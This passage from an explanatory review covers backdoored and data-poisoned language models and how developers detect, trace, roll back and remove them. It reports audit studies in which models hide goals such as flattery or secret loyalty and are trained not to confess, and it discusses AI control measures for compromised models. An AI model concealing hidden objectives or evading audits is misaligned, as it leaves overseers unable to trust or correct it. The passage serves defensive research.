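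In most of the missed cases, the scanner either failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. Its last step also depends on the kind of behaviour the backdoor produces. The team used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that leaked data might need a third. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an online service. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

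All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, often the last training the model received. A model might memorise poison less strongly if it comes from a few hundred documents spread through trillions of pretraining tokens. Memorisation may also be weaker when the trigger is a subject or tone instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the idea on a model that reacted to obsessive messages about Harry Potter, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison.

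One proposed method compares the suspect model with a clean one. Researchers train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two still differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. For a backdoor that needed two conditions at once, the figures were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7. The method also requires a trustworthy model to start from and test prompts that come close to the trigger. The researchers had specified a few groups of these by hand.

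### Does an auditor need the training data?

In a 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that an outside auditor who can only query a model may miss a serious problem. But only one team worked under that restriction, and because the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

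In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of tools for examining a model. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the agent could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied openings for the model to continue, a higher rate than with any tool that looked inside the model.

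This doesn't contradict the 2025 experiment, because the agent never had the training data. But it suggests that access to the parameters alone may help less than expected, at least when the investigator is a fairly small model. Of the models audited, those trained on documents describing their behaviour were the easiest to audit. The best tools gave little advantage on models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

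Many of these behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. When *Phantom Transfer* questioned models with an unconditional preference, a judge thought something was wrong every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The same questioning worked much less well when the preference had a trigger.

### Running the training data back through the model

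Banerjee suggests that the developer search more systematically by running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. A conventional backdoor's trigger has to be somewhere in the poisoned documents, so the developer would eventually feed it to the model without having to guess it. The developer could then compare passages that set off the same bad behaviour to find the text they share.

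*ToxScreen* (2026) supports part of this idea. The researchers knew what the attacker wanted the model to do but not the trigger. They ranked candidate strings by how often each caused that behaviour, and this recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger mathematically never found it, and instead produced other strings that could jailbreak the model. Replay would take its candidate strings from the training data.

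It might even find an unreliable backdoor. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger worked on only 1.8% of single attempts, but they had planted about 500,000 documents. If each document set off the backdoor at that rate, the developer would see about 9,000 cases. The real number could be much lower, because they measured the rate on command-line tasks, which are different from reading a technical note.

The proposal depends on the saved data being a complete record of what the model trained on, including any poison, since an intruder could remove the poison after training and leave nothing to find. Banerjee also notes that the developer may need to know what kind of behaviour to watch for, though only a few kinds are truly dangerous. Replay could easily miss an inductive backdoor, because its trigger need not be in the data. An attack that creates a general preference has no trigger for replay to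 find.

Cost is the other obstacle. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and simply reading the token takes two. Reflection's model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, so reading each distinct token once would take:

replay cost / training cost ≈ (2 × 13.7) / (6 × 23.8) ≈ 19%

The model would also have to generate a response to each passage, and another program would have to check each response. If the data were split into passages of 1,000 tokens, there would be 13.7 billion responses to check. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise 13,700 false alarms, although real triggers should stand out because the same text would repeatedly cause the same behaviour. A developer could start with the post-training data, which is small enough to replay with little compute and often comes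 from outside suppliers.

Sometimes investigators know the bad behaviour but have no list of possible triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Tracing the poison to its source

Once a developer knows the trigger, a text search of the saved data may find the poisoned documents. Provenance records can then show how they got in. If the trigger is a general situation rather than specific text, or the documents are worded differently, the developer needs a way to identify which examples taught the model the behaviour.

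*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested a method for finding poisoned data in a set of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Starting from a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision by tracing the model's internal representations. Methods based on parameter gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) starts from users' reports of malicious code suggestions and looks for the fine-tuning files responsible.

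Both approaches work only after someone has seen the bad behaviour. They also search fine-tuning data, where a developer can examine every candidate. Neither result shows that the same precision is possible across billions of pretraining documents. Banerjee and Aarne list this kind of targeted search as an open problem, but consider it more manageable than finding every possible kind of poison.

### Going back and training again

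A checkpoint saved before the model saw any poison can't contain the backdoor. The developer can return to it, remove the poisoned data and continue training. How much work this saves depends on when the first poisoned document appeared. If *n* poisoned documents are scattered at random through a training run, on average:

position of the first one = 1 / (n + 1) of the way through

With 250 poisoned documents, the last clean checkpoint would come about 0.4% of the way through training. In a run as long as Reflection's, that is about 95 billion of the 23.8 trillion tokens, so the developer would have to repeat almost all of pretraining. A later checkpoint might have been trained on too few poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, since 100 weren't enough for the gibberish attack, but relying on this would be risky for any other behaviour.

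Recovering from poisoned post-training data takes much less retraining than recovering from poisoned pretraining data. The developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, provided it still has a copy of that model and is confident that the poison entered after pretraining.

A developer that retrains from scratch doesn't need a clean checkpoint, but it still has to find the poison, because training again on the same data could plant the same backdoor. It also has to check any synthetic data the compromised model produced and investigate how the attacker got in, or the next run may be poisoned too.

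### Removing a backdoor from the model

Repairing the existing model would be far cheaper than retraining it. If the trigger is known, the developer can train the model to ignore it or edit the parameters directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, take the second approach. They compare the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger, which gives a direction associated with the backdoor. They then change the parameters so that the model can no longer write in that direction:

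W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

Here W is a block of parameters that adds to the model's internal state, b is the backdoor direction, and u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing all of b made the model more willing to give harmful answers, because b overlapped with the refusal directions. When only u was removed, the method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences tested, including 0% for attacks that inserted malicious code, and largely preserved the model's abilities and safety.

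Finding a trace of the trigger inside a model isn't always enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched languages in response to a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the language switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch.

Kim and colleagues say that when the trigger is unknown, the results of existing removal methods vary between models and attacks. One newer idea is for developers to plant their own backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also disables the attacker's.

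*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor affects others, using eight backdoors and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, and so did removing the backdoors that changed letter case. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of the other kinds. Training on the same amount of clean text, about 84 million tokens, had no noticeable effect on any of the backdoors.

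*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) had more success with agents that use software tools. Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing the second then erased almost all the rest. No original backdoor survived when both triggers were of the same general type. The models still showed internal traces of recognising the original trigger but no longer acted on it.

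The researchers could measure these successes because they knew the original triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would see normal behaviour whether or not the removal had worked, and couldn't be sure of choosing a backdoor similar enough to the attacker's. The procedure might lower the risk in a downloaded model that nobody can retrain, but it can't show that the model is safe.

### When the discovery comes late

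A late discovery makes every option harder. If a company finds an intruder but can't tell when they first got in, it doesn't know how far back to go for a backup it can trust. Mercor's clients at least know the dates of its break-in.

| Option | Intrusion found during training | Intrusion found after release |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the data | Logs and original files probably still exist | The developer or supplier may have deleted them |
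| Return to a checkpoint | The developer loses the training done since then | The developer must also repeat post-training and safety tests, if a clean checkpoint still exists |
| Retrain | One model is late | Later models may also need retraining if they learned from the first one's output |
| Remove the backdoor | The developer can wait for a clean model instead | Removal may be the fastest temporary repair, but doesn't reach copies that other people hold |

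A company that runs a model only on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once. If the company has published the model's parameters, other people may have adapted or compressed them, or merged them into new models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such copies can stay in service after the developer withdraws the original, and that it may be unclear whether the backdoor survived the changes. Publishing the trigger would help the copies' owners test for the backdoor, but would also give other attackers a way to use it.

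Replacing a coding agent also doesn't repair the code it has already written. Its users would have to find and review that code, which is much easier if they recorded which model wrote each change.

A developer might have to keep a suspect model running while it trains a replacement. Banerjee and Aarne recommend methods from AI control, a field that tries to make models safe to use even if they are compromised. These include monitoring the model's actions, giving it only narrow tasks and running it in an isolated environment. An agent without permission to delete backups can't destroy them on command, whatever its trigger. These limits protect less well against a model that gives biased advice or writes subtly flawed code, because the harm is in the work people asked it to do.
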